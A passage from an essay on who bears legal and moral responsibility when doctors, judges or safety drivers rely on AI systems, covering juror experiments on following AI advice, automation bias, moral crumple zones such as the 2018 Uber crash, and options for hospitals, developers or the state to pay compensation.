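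Choosing a treatment is different, because both options can cause harm. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how 2,000 US adults would judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults. In every version, a dose of chemotherapy had harmed a woman with ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision:

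| | The AI recommended this dose | The AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor gave the standard dose** | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| **The doctor gave a nonstandard dose** | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points, whether the doctor chose the standard dose or a nonstandard one. Ratings were also 0.29 points higher for the standard dose, whether or not the AI had recommended the dose given. Jurors might therefore give AI advice more weight than Price and colleagues think current law does.

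Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These doctors were more lenient overall, but they too gave the lowest rating, 5.31, to a doctor who chose a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice.

These experiments show that doctors have a legal reason to defer to AI, but they don't show whether doctors actually do. Participants heard no expert witnesses and didn't discuss the case with other jurors, and most real malpractice cases settle before trial. Doctors may also defer for reasons unrelated to the law, such as automation bias. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists reading chest X-rays missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported the image as normal. A legal rule that punishes doctors for disagreeing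 with AI could make such errors more common.

### The moral crumple zone

A radiologist who is blamed for disagreeing with AI has at least made a choice, but sometimes the person blamed had very little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

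One of her examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept misclassifying her, and warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber's system had also disabled the car's original safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Chiodo and colleagues report that criminal liability fell on the driver.

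The driver bore some of the blame because she had been looking down, allegedly at her phone. But Wagner cites research showing that people need about ten seconds to regain even basic control of a self-driving car. He suggests that companies' reasons for putting a driver in the car include reassuring the public and making a specific person liable after an accident.

The nearest human is not always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Its operators could not see that anything was wrong, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public. Elish is also writing about public blame, which may differ from legal liability.

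A radiologist has much more control than the Uber driver if she can study each image and disagree with the software. She has less control if the hospital chooses the software, decides how sensitive its alerts are and gives her too many scans to read carefully. A jury that sees only the scan she got wrong may overlook these limits on her control. A judge with too many drafts to check is in a similar position, except that immunity protects her from paying damages. Her mistakes can still hurt her reputation and the defendant.

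### Who else could pay

A doctor's involvement can also protect the company that made the software. Price and colleagues note that US courts have mostly refused to hold developers of healthcare software liable for defective products, on the assumption that the software only advises and the doctor decides. Companies can encourage this view, and HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* recommends making clear in marketing and training that AI tools are an adjunct. Protecting the developer is fair if doctors can check the output, but if they can't, the developer escapes liability because of a safeguard that doesn't work.

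Compensation, at least, does not require a human decision-maker, because developers sometimes accept liability voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics carries malpractice insurance for IDx-DR, software that checks for diabetic eye damage without a doctor reading the image, and takes responsibility for injuries the software causes. A patient may find it easier to get compensation from this company than from a hospital and a developer that blame each other.

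Hospitals are another possible payer. They are usually liable for the negligence of their employees, though many American doctors are independent contractors. A court could also hold a hospital responsible for choosing bad software. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) advises hospitals to reduce their risk through their contracts with developers. An advantage of making hospitals pay is that they choose the software and set the workload, so they can do more than a single doctor to prevent mistakes.

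But it could also discourage them from adopting useful software. Price and colleagues imagine doctors, hospitals and developers sharing the cost of 150 injuries equally, so that each pays for 50. AI then reduces the number of injuries by a share *r*, but the hospital takes over the doctors' part and pays for two-thirds of the remaining injuries. The hospital is better off only if

2/3 × 150 × (1 − *r*) < 50

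which means that *r* must be more than 50%. If AI prevented 40% of the injuries, the hospital would pay for 60 instead of 50. It would have a financial reason to reject software that spared 60 patients from harm.

Another option is to share liability. In one survey of European radiologists, cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm from AI, and another 41% favored sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. Chiodo and colleagues suggest following English cases in which workers developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove which employer had caused the disease, so the courts made each pay according to its share of the exposure. The comparison is imperfect because there is no obvious way to measure how much of a diagnosis came from the radiologist and how much from the software, whereas a court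 can estimate how long someone worked for each employer.

Chiodo and colleagues think that the more involved a human is in a decision, the harder it is to tell whether the human or the software caused a mistake. If a doctor only approves the final answer, her contribution is easy to identify. If she and the software exchange questions and suggestions throughout, a record of the exchange may explain the decision better, but their contributions to the mistake are harder to separate.

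Patients also need evidence, and Berz argues that English courts could draw conclusions against a hospital that failed to keep records of what its software did. She relies on a case in which the court treated a worker's evidence about noise more favorably because the employer had not measured noise levels as it should have. This approach would give hospitals a reason to keep logs and stop them from benefiting when software is hard to explain.

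In the courts, the state is the obvious party to pay compensation, because it chooses the software and employs the judges. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* proposes combining standards, investigation and compensation for medical AI. A legislature could apply the same idea to bail and compensate people jailed partly because of a faulty risk score. The judge would keep her immunity, so she would have no new reason to fear lawsuits. It might still be hard to prove that the score changed her ruling.

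### What a named person can still offer

Even when institutions pay, there is a reason to have a particular judge or doctor answer for a decision, because institutional responsibility can leave nobody feeling responsible. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who used the Therac-25 accidents to illustrate "the problem of many hands". So many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to tell what any one of them should answer for.

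A named doctor can tell a patient from memory why she dismissed a spot on a scan, and the patient can ask whether she would do so again. The doctor can also apologize for her own decision. The hospital can pay compensation and change its procedures, but it can't give a first-hand account of reading the scan. If the doctor knows she will have to face the patient, she also has a reason to refuse to sign a report she hasn't had time to check.

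A named doctor can explain a wrong diagnosis only if she made the decision. A doctor who approved a draft without looking at the scan can explain why she trusted the software, but not why a spot on the scan seemed harmless. Naming her then gives the patient someone to blame but no explanation of the diagnosis.

The person who explains a decision doesn't have to be the one who pays compensation if it is wrong. Judges give reasons in their own names without owing damages for their mistakes, and a hospital could likewise compensate patients while its doctors explained what went wrong. Doctors might speak more openly if an honest answer could not cost them money. They might also take less care, although a regulator could still discipline them and their patients would still know who had made the mistake.
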